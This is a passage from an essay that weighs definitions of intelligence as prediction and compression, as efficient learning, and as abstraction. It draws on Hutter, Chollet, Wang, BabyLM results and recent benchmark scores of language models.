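Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further than Hutter in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). Introducing an interview with him, MIT's Poggio Lab summarizes his thesis as "substrate-independent prediction," meaning that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of, and is continuous from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. He holds that language models have real intelligence and don't merely imitate it. According to Penguin Australia, he also thinks certain AI systems have a claim to consciousness and free will.

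His account tries to derive goals from prediction. In the blog Lessonist's version, a bacterium has a model of its surroundings that includes what might happen if it swims straight on, tumbles, or switches a gene on or off. Evolution improves these models. Once the model includes the bacterium itself and shapes its behavior, the bacterium has the goal of staying alive.

However, accuracy alone can't produce this goal. A bacterium that correctly predicted its own starvation and stayed put would have an accurate model but leave no descendants. The goal comes from natural selection, which favours models that lead to survival. The account also makes intelligence extremely common and doesn't include the threshold that Coelho Mollo wanted.

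### Compression and benchmark scores

If intelligence is prediction, models that compress text better should also do better on other tasks. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with 31 openly available models. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, using at least about 100 million characters of each. The text had to be recent because a model that has memorized a page can compress it to almost nothing. They compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

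Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.93. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The result held across models from different organizations that varied in size, design and training data. For mathematics, Huang and colleagues excluded the Qwen models because their training data apparently included some of the test questions, and they scored higher than their compression predicted.

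The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the test. For example, compression of computer code was a poor guide to scores on general knowledge. A single number for intelligence would therefore depend on the choice of text, much as Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the choice of reference machine. Greater model size and more training could also explain the correlation by improving both compression and benchmark scores, just as they may explain the general factor. Supporters of the definition can answer that size and training raise benchmark scores by improving prediction, but the correlation is compatible with either explanation.

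Later work supports the link but makes it look more fragile. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. They suspected that the tests were too narrow and that some developers had mixed practice questions and answers into the first stage of training. So they collected new code, added tests in several programming languages, and briefly retrained every model on up to 4,995 examples to make it answer in the right format.

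After Xuyang and colleagues retrained the models, bits per character correlated strongly (−0.956) with the logarithm of the score. This means that saving a tenth of a bit per character raises a good compressor's score more than a poor one's. That pattern can't continue indefinitely, because scores stop at 100%. The fit was worse for the database language SQL than for Python. Xuyang and colleagues think compression is a promising measure of coding ability, but not yet accurate enough to replace tests. Their caution seems right, since they found the pattern only after retraining the models and changing the scale.

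*Information Capacity* (2025) assumes that compression and intelligence are linked, and measures a model's compression relative to the computation it uses. Larger models compress better but use more computation, and models of different sizes from the same series score about the same. This measure would fit Kurzweil's definition of intelligence, which includes limited resources.

### What current systems can do

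Language models have improved very quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. Epoch corrected the set in between, reducing it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of a rise that large.

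METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a figure of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, a 2023 model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

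In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

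### How much of the credit belongs to prediction

Text prediction accounts for only part of these systems' abilities. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A proof can earn full marks even if hardly anyone would have written it, so this stage can reward a model for departing from the most predictable text.

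Huang and colleagues can't settle how much each stage contributes, because they tested only models that had no training beyond the first. They explain that fine-tuned models are no longer general-purpose compressors. Later training could therefore make a model better at mathematics but worse at compressing Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues cite a common belief that models acquire their intelligence in the first stage, but that belief predates the reasoning models that began to appear in late 2024.

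Even so, reinforcement learning depends on the original model sometimes producing correct solutions. If a correct solution takes 7 bits to encode under that model, the model will produce it about once in 128 attempts, and training can reinforce the successes. If the solution takes 40 bits, the model will need about a trillion attempts, so there will probably be nothing to reinforce. A better predictor of good mathematical writing produces more successes to learn from. Prediction therefore accounts for much of the breadth of these models and does much to make the later training possible, but it probably does not account for all of the rise in FrontierMath scores.

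Some of a system's capability may come from outside the model. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) points out that compression scores describe only the model, while tools, feedback and repeated attempts let the complete system do much more than the model can alone.

If every kind of learning counts as prediction, the definition no longer explains why predicting text in particular worked so well. A defender could face this problem in arguing that reinforcement learning is also prediction because the model learns which actions will earn a reward.

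### A predictor that does nothing

Chen observes that if intelligence is prediction, two people who correctly predict rain are equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella, and a weather-forecasting system is intelligent too. A perfect predictor might want nothing and do nothing. Chen therefore defines intelligence, in the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction."

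Chen divides prediction into two kinds. Spontaneous prediction is thinking through possible actions and their consequences without an outside prompt, and revising the probabilities as news comes in. Reactive prediction is fast and relies on recognizing patterns, as when someone jumps out of a truck's way. To benefit from either, an agent has to think of possible actions and judge how good their results would be, which Chen calls "gainability". In his example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. Chen considers the second person more intelligent, even though both made the same prediction.

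Hutter's simpler reply is that goals can be added. His formal definition of intelligence combines compression with maximizing utility, so he never claimed that compression was all of intelligence. AIXI, for example, uses its predictions to choose the action with the highest expected reward. The person without the umbrella may just not mind getting wet, and most people wouldn't think her less intelligent for that.

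A real machine needs more than a predictor and a goal. A chess position allows roughly 30 moves, so there are about 600 trillion possible sequences of ten moves. A perfect predictor could determine where any one of them leads, but unless it has AIXI's unlimited computing power, it also needs a way to choose which ones to examine. Language models partly avoid this problem because predicting what a good player or programmer would do next already suggests an action. But a model that only predicted people would also reproduce their mistakes, which is one reason to add reinforcement learning.

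The objection therefore shows that prediction is not a complete definition of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out that prediction is a large part of it. Chen's addition supplies much of what is missing but makes the definition less exact. He accepts that observers can disagree about what counts as a benefit. For example, they might disagree about whether licking a wound helps an animal.

### The five cases

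The chess program predicts very well where a line of play leads. It could also help compress records of expert games. Recording a move takes 5 bits if 32 moves are equally likely, but only 1 bit if the program gives that move a probability of 1/2. The program can't predict anything outside chess, so it has very little intelligence by this definition.

Natural selection keeps traits that worked in the past, without predicting future changes such as a shift in climate. Agüera y Arcas counts the organisms it produces, even bacteria, as intelligent because they carry predictive models that selection has improved.

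The woman with the billion dollars predicts no better than she did the day before, so anyone who defines intelligence as prediction alone would say she is no more intelligent. Whether she is more intelligent by Chen's definition is less clear. The windfall doesn't count, because she didn't get it by predicting anything. But money gives her many more actions to choose from, and for Chen a wider choice of actions increases gainability. To avoid concluding that money made her more intelligent, he would have to compare her with people who have the same means, as Yudkowsky does.

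After one demonstration, the pupil can predict which moves are legal and roughly what will follow from them. If she has to predict each move before seeing it, learning quickly shortens her encoding of the moves, because each surprise adds bits and she soon stops being surprised. Under the rules of Hutter's contest, what she already knew about other games would count towards the size of her program.

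Agüera y Arcas considers frontier language models intelligent without qualification, the most favourable verdict so far. By Hutter's standard, the verdict depends on how much data the model compresses and whether its parameters count towards the total size. If they count, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is a hopeless way to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia, but their size hardly matters if the model compresses a large part of the internet.

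Chen, writing in January 2026, argues that today's AI agents are not intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. The claim about spontaneous prediction is hard to defend. A language model revises its probabilities with every new word it reads, and an agent that completes a task that would take a person 16 hours almost certainly has to try things, check the results and change its plan. The claim about gainability depends on whether an agent benefits when its user does. Chen allows that a person who works only for the good of her family acts intelligently, because she values their good. He would have to explain why a machine that works towards its user's goal is different.

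## Intelligence as efficient learning

A child in the United States has probably heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of twelve. By then she can follow a film, argue with her parents and learn a card game from a friend in ten minutes. Language models can do many similar things, but only after training on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. If intelligence is efficient learning, the main thing to explain is how people learn so much from so little language.

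### Buying skill

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" it by writing knowledge of the task into the program, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying enough training data. OpenAI trained its program Five on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But after OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to win. Five could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

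Chollet's extreme example of this is a program much like Block's lookup table, except that in a new situation it does what worked in the most similar situation it has stored. The program barely generalizes, but with unlimited data it could master any video game.

As Wang argued about IQ tests, skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, because a strong chess player must have learned the game with abilities that also help her learn other things. A chess program may owe its skill entirely to its engineers. In that case, Chollet says, the intelligence is theirs, and the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone has written a proof. He therefore rejects the complaint that critics change the criteria for intelligence whenever a machine masters something, since he holds that playing chess was never a sign of intelligence in a machine.

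### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a learner gains relative to what it knew at the start, the experience it needed and how hard it was to generalize from that experience. His formula separates the learner from what it produces. The learner practises a task, gets feedback, and ends up with a fixed program for doing the task. A test then measures that program's skill. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is a learner, and the network it produces for one game is a fixed program. With the notation slightly simplified, the formula is

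I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Some of the terms describe the tasks and the training:

- The average covers the learner's scope, which is every task that the evaluator values and that the learner can learn well enough.
- ω is the value of the task. It is subjective, and an evaluator interested in human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that don't matter to people.
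- θ is the skill threshold, the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- C is a curriculum, or one possible course of practice and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the learner reaches the threshold, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.

The remaining part, GD ÷ (P + E), measures efficiency using description length. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long.

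P stands for priors, the share of those 1,000 bits that the learner has at the start. If writing out the solution would still take 800 bits given the learner's initial state, P is 0.2. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so speaking French doesn't raise a chess player's P.

E stands for experience, the relevant new information the learner receives during practice. At each step, an evaluator works out how many bits the latest data would save, given what the learner has absorbed so far. The evaluator then adds these savings and divides the total by 1,000. A lesson that supplies 300 bits of the solution gives an E of 0.3. Repeating the lesson adds nothing if the learner absorbed all of it, but counts in full if she absorbed none, so E can exceed 1, unlike P.

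Generalization difficulty (GD) is how much the test demands beyond practice. It is the share of the test solution left unexplained by the learner's initial state and the shortest program that would have been perfect during practice, taken together. (Chollet's text calls GD the share that these explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.) GD is zero if doing what worked in practice is enough to pass the test.

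In Chollet's example, a learner labels points on a line. During practice, it sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". The learner is then tested on −0.1, and the short rule fails because the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for surprises takes more than the shortest summary of the past. The example isn't very convincing, because the short rule would have been right if −0.1 had been labeled "false". But it shows where he differs from Legg and Hutter, whose formula gives higher scores to agents that expect the simplest pattern.

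Now suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a GD of 0.8, and set ω, θ and the probability of success to 1:

| | P | E | GD ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 ÷ 2.0 = 0.4 |

The fast learner scores four times as high. The slow learner might have sat through the same lesson six times (6 × 0.3 = 1.8) and absorbed it only at the end.

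Prior knowledge lowers a score in two ways. It increases P, and it limits GD, because a learner that starts with 20% of the solution can be missing at most 80% of it. If the fast learner had started with a P of 0.6, her GD could have been at most 0.4, and with the same experience she would have scored at most 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on K. Chollet presents the formula mainly as a change of perspective and leaves computable approximations for later. To compare real systems, he recommends choosing ones with similar priors, giving them tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, and measuring how much experience each needs to reach the same skill. He designed the ARC-AGI tests based on these ideas.

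### Relevant information and raw examples

Skill-acquisition efficiency differs from sample efficiency, which only counts examples. Suppose two pupils learn a game equally well. One watches ten well-chosen rounds. The other watches the same ten and then 990 more that repeat what she already understands. If we count everything they watched, the second pupil is a hundred times less sample-efficient, but E is the same for both. Sample efficiency also ignores head starts like the bridge player's, whereas P corrects for them.

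The number of words a language model reads therefore can't serve directly as the measure of experience in Chollet's formula. Most of the internet has nothing to do with long division, for example, and much of what does is repetitive. But if a model has to see a fact hundreds of times before retaining it, nearly every repeat counts toward its experience. Language models take in far more raw data than people do, but no one has measured how large the gap is in relevant information.

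### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang also treats learning as central, but defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". By "insufficient" he means that the system has limited computing power, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and may be urgent, and that the system may not know enough to solve them. A doctor in an emergency room works under these conditions. She can't wait for every test result or consider every disease, so she relies on her experience with similar patients and changes her mind when new results arrive. For Wang, intelligence is coping in this way, which AIXI never has to do because it has unlimited computing power.

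Wang's definition explains better than Chollet's why people guess, forget, use rules of thumb, and give a rough answer now and a better one later. These behaviors make sense when time is limited, though they would look like defects in a mind with unlimited time. Chollet's formula has no term for time or computing power, so a learner who studies three examples for a year can score as high as one who needs a minute. He suggests that researchers could add other measures of efficiency, such as the time, energy, and risk taken to gain experience.

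Chollet's definition better explains than Wang's how two people with the same skill can differ in intelligence, because it separates what they learned from what they already knew. It also specifies what to measure. Wang thinks intelligence comes in degrees, but his definition gives no way to calculate them.

### How much text people and machines need

Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bigger is not always better* that an American child hears fewer than 100 million words by the onset of adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on up to 15 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears. Comparable figures for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find because many developers treat their training data as a trade secret.

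The figures for children are rough too. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023), children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year, which would give 10 to 35 million by age five. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives about 50 million by that age. These disagreements are small compared with a factor of 100,000.

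Similar gaps appear in games and driving. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2, while few people could accumulate even one year of playing time. Chollet cites a study in which 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a neural network to drive by imitation. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever pointed out in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours.

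### Training on a child's budget

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports on the first round, which had over 30 entries. The winning models outperformed some that had trained on trillions of words. Wilcox and colleagues, who organized the challenge, say some of the best entries scored within a few percentage points of people at judging grammar.

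The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with roughly 90% for individual people.

The models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists argue about. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A rule that moves the first "is" produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on transcripts of speech around children don't reliably follow the correct rule. In another set of tests, a model scored barely above chance at forming questions. Training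 on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help with this, and mostly improved what the models could already do.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their entry ranked first on the 10-million-word leaderboard on 8 September 2026, with a score of 42.25. They say an AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed it. The score is an average of nine very different measures, not the percentage of English the model understands. On questions about everyday physical actions, the ten entries they compare scored between 36 and 41, where guessing gives 37.5. The standings are not official results, since the workshop is scheduled for late October, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

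The same ten entries scored only 67% to 73% on BLiMP, below the 81% that a model reached in 2024. A rule change may be part of the reason. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that models did better the more times they trained on the same text, so the organizers limited repetition from 2025. A model can still train on a 100-million-word collection ten times, while a child normally hears a remark once, so the models get more exposure to language than the word limit suggests.

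### Learning within a prompt

Large language models can also learn quickly. If a user invents a rule for writing dates and includes three examples in a prompt, a capable model will usually apply the rule to a fourth date without any change to its parameters. A model may need no more examples than a person for this kind of learning.

But this quick learning depends on earlier, slower training. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM's budget couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work showing that the internal mechanisms for learning from a prompt develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

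Someone could therefore argue that training a language model corresponds to human evolution, and that a child's learning corresponds to what a model does with a prompt. The comparison with 100 million words would then be unfair to the model. This analogy fits quick learning fairly well, but training also teaches a model law, French and organic chemistry, which people have to learn during their lives. A model also loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless someone stores it, while the child still remembers the card game the next week.

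### Knowledge from evolution

Chollet attributes much of people's efficiency to what they inherit. Following a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, he says that people are born with a basic sense of number and space, and that they are born expecting objects to hold together and persist and agents to pursue goals. People do best on tasks that resemble something their ancestors had to do. For example, they come close to the best answer when they look for the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but do worse than one of the simplest known methods when they look for the longest.

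The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be, because the sentences they hear are compatible with endless different grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the right one. Wilcox and colleagues explain how a neural network could test this. If a network with no built-in grammar learned the correct rules from a child's input, such constraints would not be necessary. BabyLM models haven't yet learned the rules for the difficult constructions, so they haven't refuted Chomsky's argument, but their failure doesn't confirm it either, since some other network might succeed. Researchers could also build the proposed constraints into a model and measure how much less data it needed.

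Inherited knowledge probably can't explain the whole gap. Chollet notes that natural selection passes on information slowly, and only about features of the world that affect survival and stay the same for a very long time. Sutskever grants that evolution may have helped people a great deal with seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have helped with those. He thinks people's success at learning them suggests that people are simply better learners.

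Evolution could still have produced the better learning method. Chollet counts innate learning strategies as part of intelligence and treats innate knowledge as an advantage to correct for. His formula doesn't fully separate the two, because P, the term for priors, includes anything in the learner's initial state that shortens the solution, and the learning method is part of that state.

### Richer experience

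Children learn language from more than text. Bazin and colleagues point out that parents gesture, look at things with the child and name objects that both can see. Wilcox and colleagues add that a model in its first stage of training only observes language, while a child takes part in conversations. For example, a child can point at something and ask what it is called.

If this explains the gap, models should need fewer words when they get pictures, feedback or speech meant for children, but so far they haven't clearly done so. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry beat the organizers' own models at learning from text and images, although that round introduced a new collection of both. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues let entrants' models learn from a larger model's feedback. Some of these entries beat the organizers' models, but models that learned from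 text alone generally scored higher. Speech addressed to children made no consistent difference.

These results are weak evidence against the explanation, because a captioned photograph offers much less to learn from than a day with a parent. Charpentier and colleagues also suspect that the design of the image track limited its models' performance. A fairer test would let a model act, ask questions and observe the consequences. Choosing one's input may matter too. Bazin and colleagues report that arranging texts from easy to hard didn't reliably help, but that using the model's own predictions to determine the order had a substantial effect. Vision can't be essential, since children who are born blind also learn to talk.

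### Bigger brains and cheap data

Some defenders of current methods think models need so many examples partly because they are small. Larger networks generally learn more from each example. By one rough estimate, game-playing networks are about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are ten to a hundred times smaller than the human brain. On this view, poor sample efficiency in a small network is weak evidence about the learning method.

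The obvious test of this explanation is to train a very large network on a child's 100 million words. The BabyLM competition hasn't done this, since the organizers' own models had only about 31 million parameters in the smaller track and 120 million in the larger one. A large network can memorize a small collection of text instead of learning general rules from it, so the experimenter would have to prevent that. If larger networks kept needing less data, even to learn to handle unfamiliar constructions, network size would explain much of the mystery.

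Developers have also had little reason to build systems that learn from less data. A game-playing program can easily generate millions of games by playing against itself. Wilcox and colleagues argue that judging language models by performance alone has encouraged developers to use more data and discouraged research on using less.

BabyLM tests this explanation by limiting training data. The 2023 entries quickly improved on standard methods, which suggests that some of the waste was avoidable. Later rounds have not come close to producing a modern language model from the number of words a child encounters. But most entrants are small academic teams, and the budget for a whole model is tiny by a large laboratory's standards, so the competition doesn't show what a serious industrial effort could achieve.

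### A missing way of learning

Sutskever suspects that something more fundamental is missing. In the same 2025 interview, he said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He imagined two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks that models resemble the first student to an even greater degree, which could explain why they score so well on tests but make odd mistakes in ordinary work. The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues have suggested that the missing ingredient may be the ability to build causal models of the world.

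This explanation is hard to test until someone proposes a specific mechanism. A new training method that cut data requirements a thousandfold, without increasing network size or built-in knowledge, would strongly support it. The explanation would be much less plausible if larger networks, or networks with richer input, closed the gap using today's training methods.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, uses the gap in data efficiency between people and language models to argue that AGI may be further away than many of his colleagues think. His main argument is that, in people, learning from little data and coming up with new ideas probably depend on the same underlying algorithms. Language models need far more data to reach high scores, so their scores are weaker evidence that they have those algorithms. This is different from arguing that AI would need too much data to do research.

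This is only part of his case. He would be surprised by a model that matched current ones after training on a thousandth of the human text, but he wouldn't conclude that AGI was imminent. He also thinks AGI could arrive soon even with poor sample efficiency. He says that anyone without some decisive knowledge he lacks is overconfident if their median estimate for AGI is around 2029, or if they give AGI by 2029 a probability below 0.05%.

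Critics of Benson-Tilsen reply that enough data and computing power may achieve by brute force what people achieve by efficient learning. The mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026 supports this reply, at least in a field where a computer can check many of the results. If the proofs hold up, a model can find new results without learning as people do. But the publication doesn't show that the model could learn an entirely new field from a few examples, which is closer to what Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

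### Does efficiency matter when data is cheap?

Chollet concedes that someone who only wants skill at a known task, such as translation, has no reason to care how much training it took. But in 2019 he warned that neural networks handle only situations close to their training data, so more data would not lead to broad ability. That warning now looks too strong, because models trained on vast amounts of data have since done extremely well on FrontierMath and have a much wider range of skills than he was discussing.

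Goldfeder and colleagues also want to measure learning, but by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. They recommend that a system first acquire a great deal of general knowledge, which they consider an advantage and Chollet would correct for. Their measure is more useful than his for choosing a machine for a job, but less useful for understanding how learning works. They also call his definition inconsistent because he describes human intelligence as "general" only in a limited sense. This is mostly an objection to the word "general", since he specifies which tasks his formula covers.

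Efficiency matters more where data is scarce. Wilcox and colleagues mention specialized fields and languages with little written text as examples. A hospital may have seen only twenty patients with a rare disease, and money can't produce a million more. A robot that learns from falls down the stairs can make only a few attempts. An employee has to learn how a particular company works, and most of that information is not on the internet.

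Supporters of large models can reply that knowledge transfers between fields, so a model trained on all of medicine may need only a few cases of the rare disease. This is often true, and it makes scarcity less of a problem. But transfer works less well the more a new task differs from everything in the training data, and under Chollet's definition these unfamiliar tasks are the ones evaluators should use.

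### The five cases

The chess program scores close to zero by Chollet's definition because its engineers supplied nearly the whole solution, so P (priors) is close to 1 and GD (generalization difficulty) is close to 0. It isn't intelligent under Wang's definition either, because it doesn't adapt.

Natural selection has produced many useful skills, but it needs a huge amount of experience. Predators can kill animals for the same kind of mistake in every generation for thousands of years before the species stops making it. If evolution counts as a learner, nearly all of those repeats add to E, the experience term in Chollet's formula, so its score is very low. Chollet thinks people refuse to call evolution intelligent only because it isn't human-like enough, but its low score under his own formula is a better reason. Wang excludes evolution altogether.

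A woman who gains a billion dollars has the same priors as the day before and learns no more from each lesson. But she can now hire the best tutors, and because Chollet's formula averages over the curricula a learner is likely to meet, better teaching could raise her score. To avoid this, an evaluator has to compare her with other people who receive the same lessons.

The pupil is the clearest example of intelligence under this definition. She reaches a modest level of skill after one demonstration, so her E is very small. Her experience with other games increases her P, and an evaluator has to allow for that before comparing her with a child who has never played any games. Wang would also count her as intelligent, because she has to choose moves before she fully understands the game.

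The verdict on the frontier language model depends on what counts as the learner. If the learner is the training process, its efficiency is probably low, because it needed so much data to produce its extraordinary range of skills. If the learner is the finished model picking up a new task from a prompt, E may be as small as the pupil's, but P is far larger for most tasks people would think to set. The complaint about "hugely overparameterized capability" fits this definition better than any of the earlier ones. Supporters of the definition can still call the model intelligent to the extent that it learns tasks its training did little to prepare it for.

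## Intelligence as abstraction

If intelligence is abstraction, the main thing to explain is how a person who has grasped a concept from a few cases can apply it to others that look completely different. For example, someone who knows what queue-jumping is can recognize it in a supermarket, on a motorway when a driver speeds down a closing lane and squeezes in at the front, and on a hospital waiting list when the surgeon's cousin gets an early date.

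The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in *The Nature of Intelligence* (1924), defined intelligence as "the capacity for abstraction". He thought that every action begins as a vague impulse and becomes more specific until the person acts. An intelligent person can hold back the impulse and examine it while it is still only a type of action. A man short of money who decides against borrowing has ruled out every possible lender and sum at once, whereas someone who could only consider finished plans would have to reject them one by one.

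Thurstone distinguished several levels of the ability to abstract. At the lowest, an organism can find out that an action fails only by trying it. An animal with some intelligence can use a sight or smell to anticipate what is coming, but only when the thing it senses is present. A child can also imagine absent situations, though at first only by picturing her own body in them. An adult can think about kinds of experience without picturing herself at all. This suggests how a chess player copes with 600 trillion possible sequences of moves. She can reject a whole type of plan, such as exchanging queens, without examining each way of carrying it out.

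Thurstone's definition relies on the point at which an impulse becomes conscious, which makes it hard to apply to a machine. It also gives little guidance on which details a concept should leave out. "Something people do in lines" is vaguer than "queue-jumping", but wouldn't help anyone see what the driver and the surgeon's cousin have in common.

### Analogy and causal models

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has called analogy the core of cognition. In the 1980s he proposed studying it with letter-string puzzles, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Most people answer ijl, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The string xyz is harder because nothing comes after z. One elegant answer is wyz, which replaces the first letter with the one before it. Hofstadter and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who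 built a program called Copycat to solve such puzzles, describe this as conceptual slippage, in which "last" becomes "first" and "next" becomes "previous" while the overall idea stays the same.

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, turns a property of analogy into a definition. A system is intelligent with respect to a concept if, given examples of it, the system can produce further examples. Given a horse as an example of something that transports people, it might produce a car. To measure this, a set of judges scores the original examples and the new ones from 0 to 1. With each judge's scores combined, for instance by averaging, the measure is

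gap = the largest difference, for any judge, between the score of the originals and the score of the new examples

The system is intelligent to within a tolerance ε if the gap is no more than ε. Suppose one judge gives a set of genuine cartoons 0.9 and a program's imitations 0.85, while another gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The gap is the larger of the two differences, 0.2, so the program meets a tolerance of 0.2 but not one of 0.1.

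This definition is more exact than Thurstone's and covers image generators, which don't fit easily into Legg and Hutter's scheme of agents and rewards. But it doesn't require the new examples to differ from the old ones. A photocopier given a drawing of a horse produces another drawing of a horse, and no judge could tell the two apart. Ng accepts that a system can qualify by memorizing. So the definition covers abstraction only when an evaluator chooses a concept and judges that demand something new.

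In 2017, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues contrasted recognizing patterns with building models of what causes what. A falling barometer, for example, is good evidence of a coming storm, but someone who has learned only that pattern can't tell what will happen if the needle is pushed down by hand. If she also knows that low air pressure moves the needle and often comes before a storm, she can work out that pushing it won't change the weather, even if she has never seen anyone tamper with a barometer. On ordinary days she would forecast equally well with or without this knowledge, so her past predictions wouldn't reveal whether she had it.

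Lake and his colleagues think people start building causal models in infancy, with simple expectations about objects and other people's goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game assumes that the figure on the screen has a goal, and works out from its movements which objects are good and which are dangerous. Lake and his colleagues thought the neural networks of the time mostly recognized patterns, but did not claim that a neural network could never build a causal model.

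### Abstraction and sample efficiency

Abstraction and efficient learning can each occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because bright people tend to be good at both.

A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food will often avoid that taste from then on. One bad meal can be enough because rats inherit a strong tendency to link sickness with what they ate. The rat learns from very few examples, but it hasn't formed a new concept of danger that it could apply to a trap.

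A pupil who needs two years of lessons to understand that 1/2, 0.5 and 50% are the same number is a slow learner. But once she understands it, she can split a bill, work out a sale price and compare the success rates of two medicines, even if her teacher never mentioned any of these.

Researchers measure efficiency by counting what a learner needed before it succeeded, and abstraction by finding out what else it can do afterwards. Chollet's formula combines the two by dividing credit for generalizing to difficult cases by the learner's priors and experience. A learner that needed a lot of experience to form an excellent concept would therefore get a low score.

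### Changing the surface and asking for the rule

Researchers mostly test for abstraction by keeping a rule the same while changing how the problem looks, or by asking the solver to state the rule.

Researchers have used Hofstadter's letter-string puzzles for the first kind of test. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 solved them as accurately as people did. Other researchers, including Mitchell, then varied the puzzles in ways that did not affect people's performance, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse.

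Much of the newer work uses Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles or puzzles like them. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Researchers usually give language models the grids as digits, one for each colour. The choice of digits is arbitrary, so replacing them with punctuation marks leaves the puzzle unchanged. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this replacement lowered the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one set of ARC-AGI puzzles from about 79% to 65%. The model seems to have relied partly on the digits, although it still solved most of the puzzles. Some of the drop could have come from difficulty reading rows of punctuation.

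### Right answers from unintended rules

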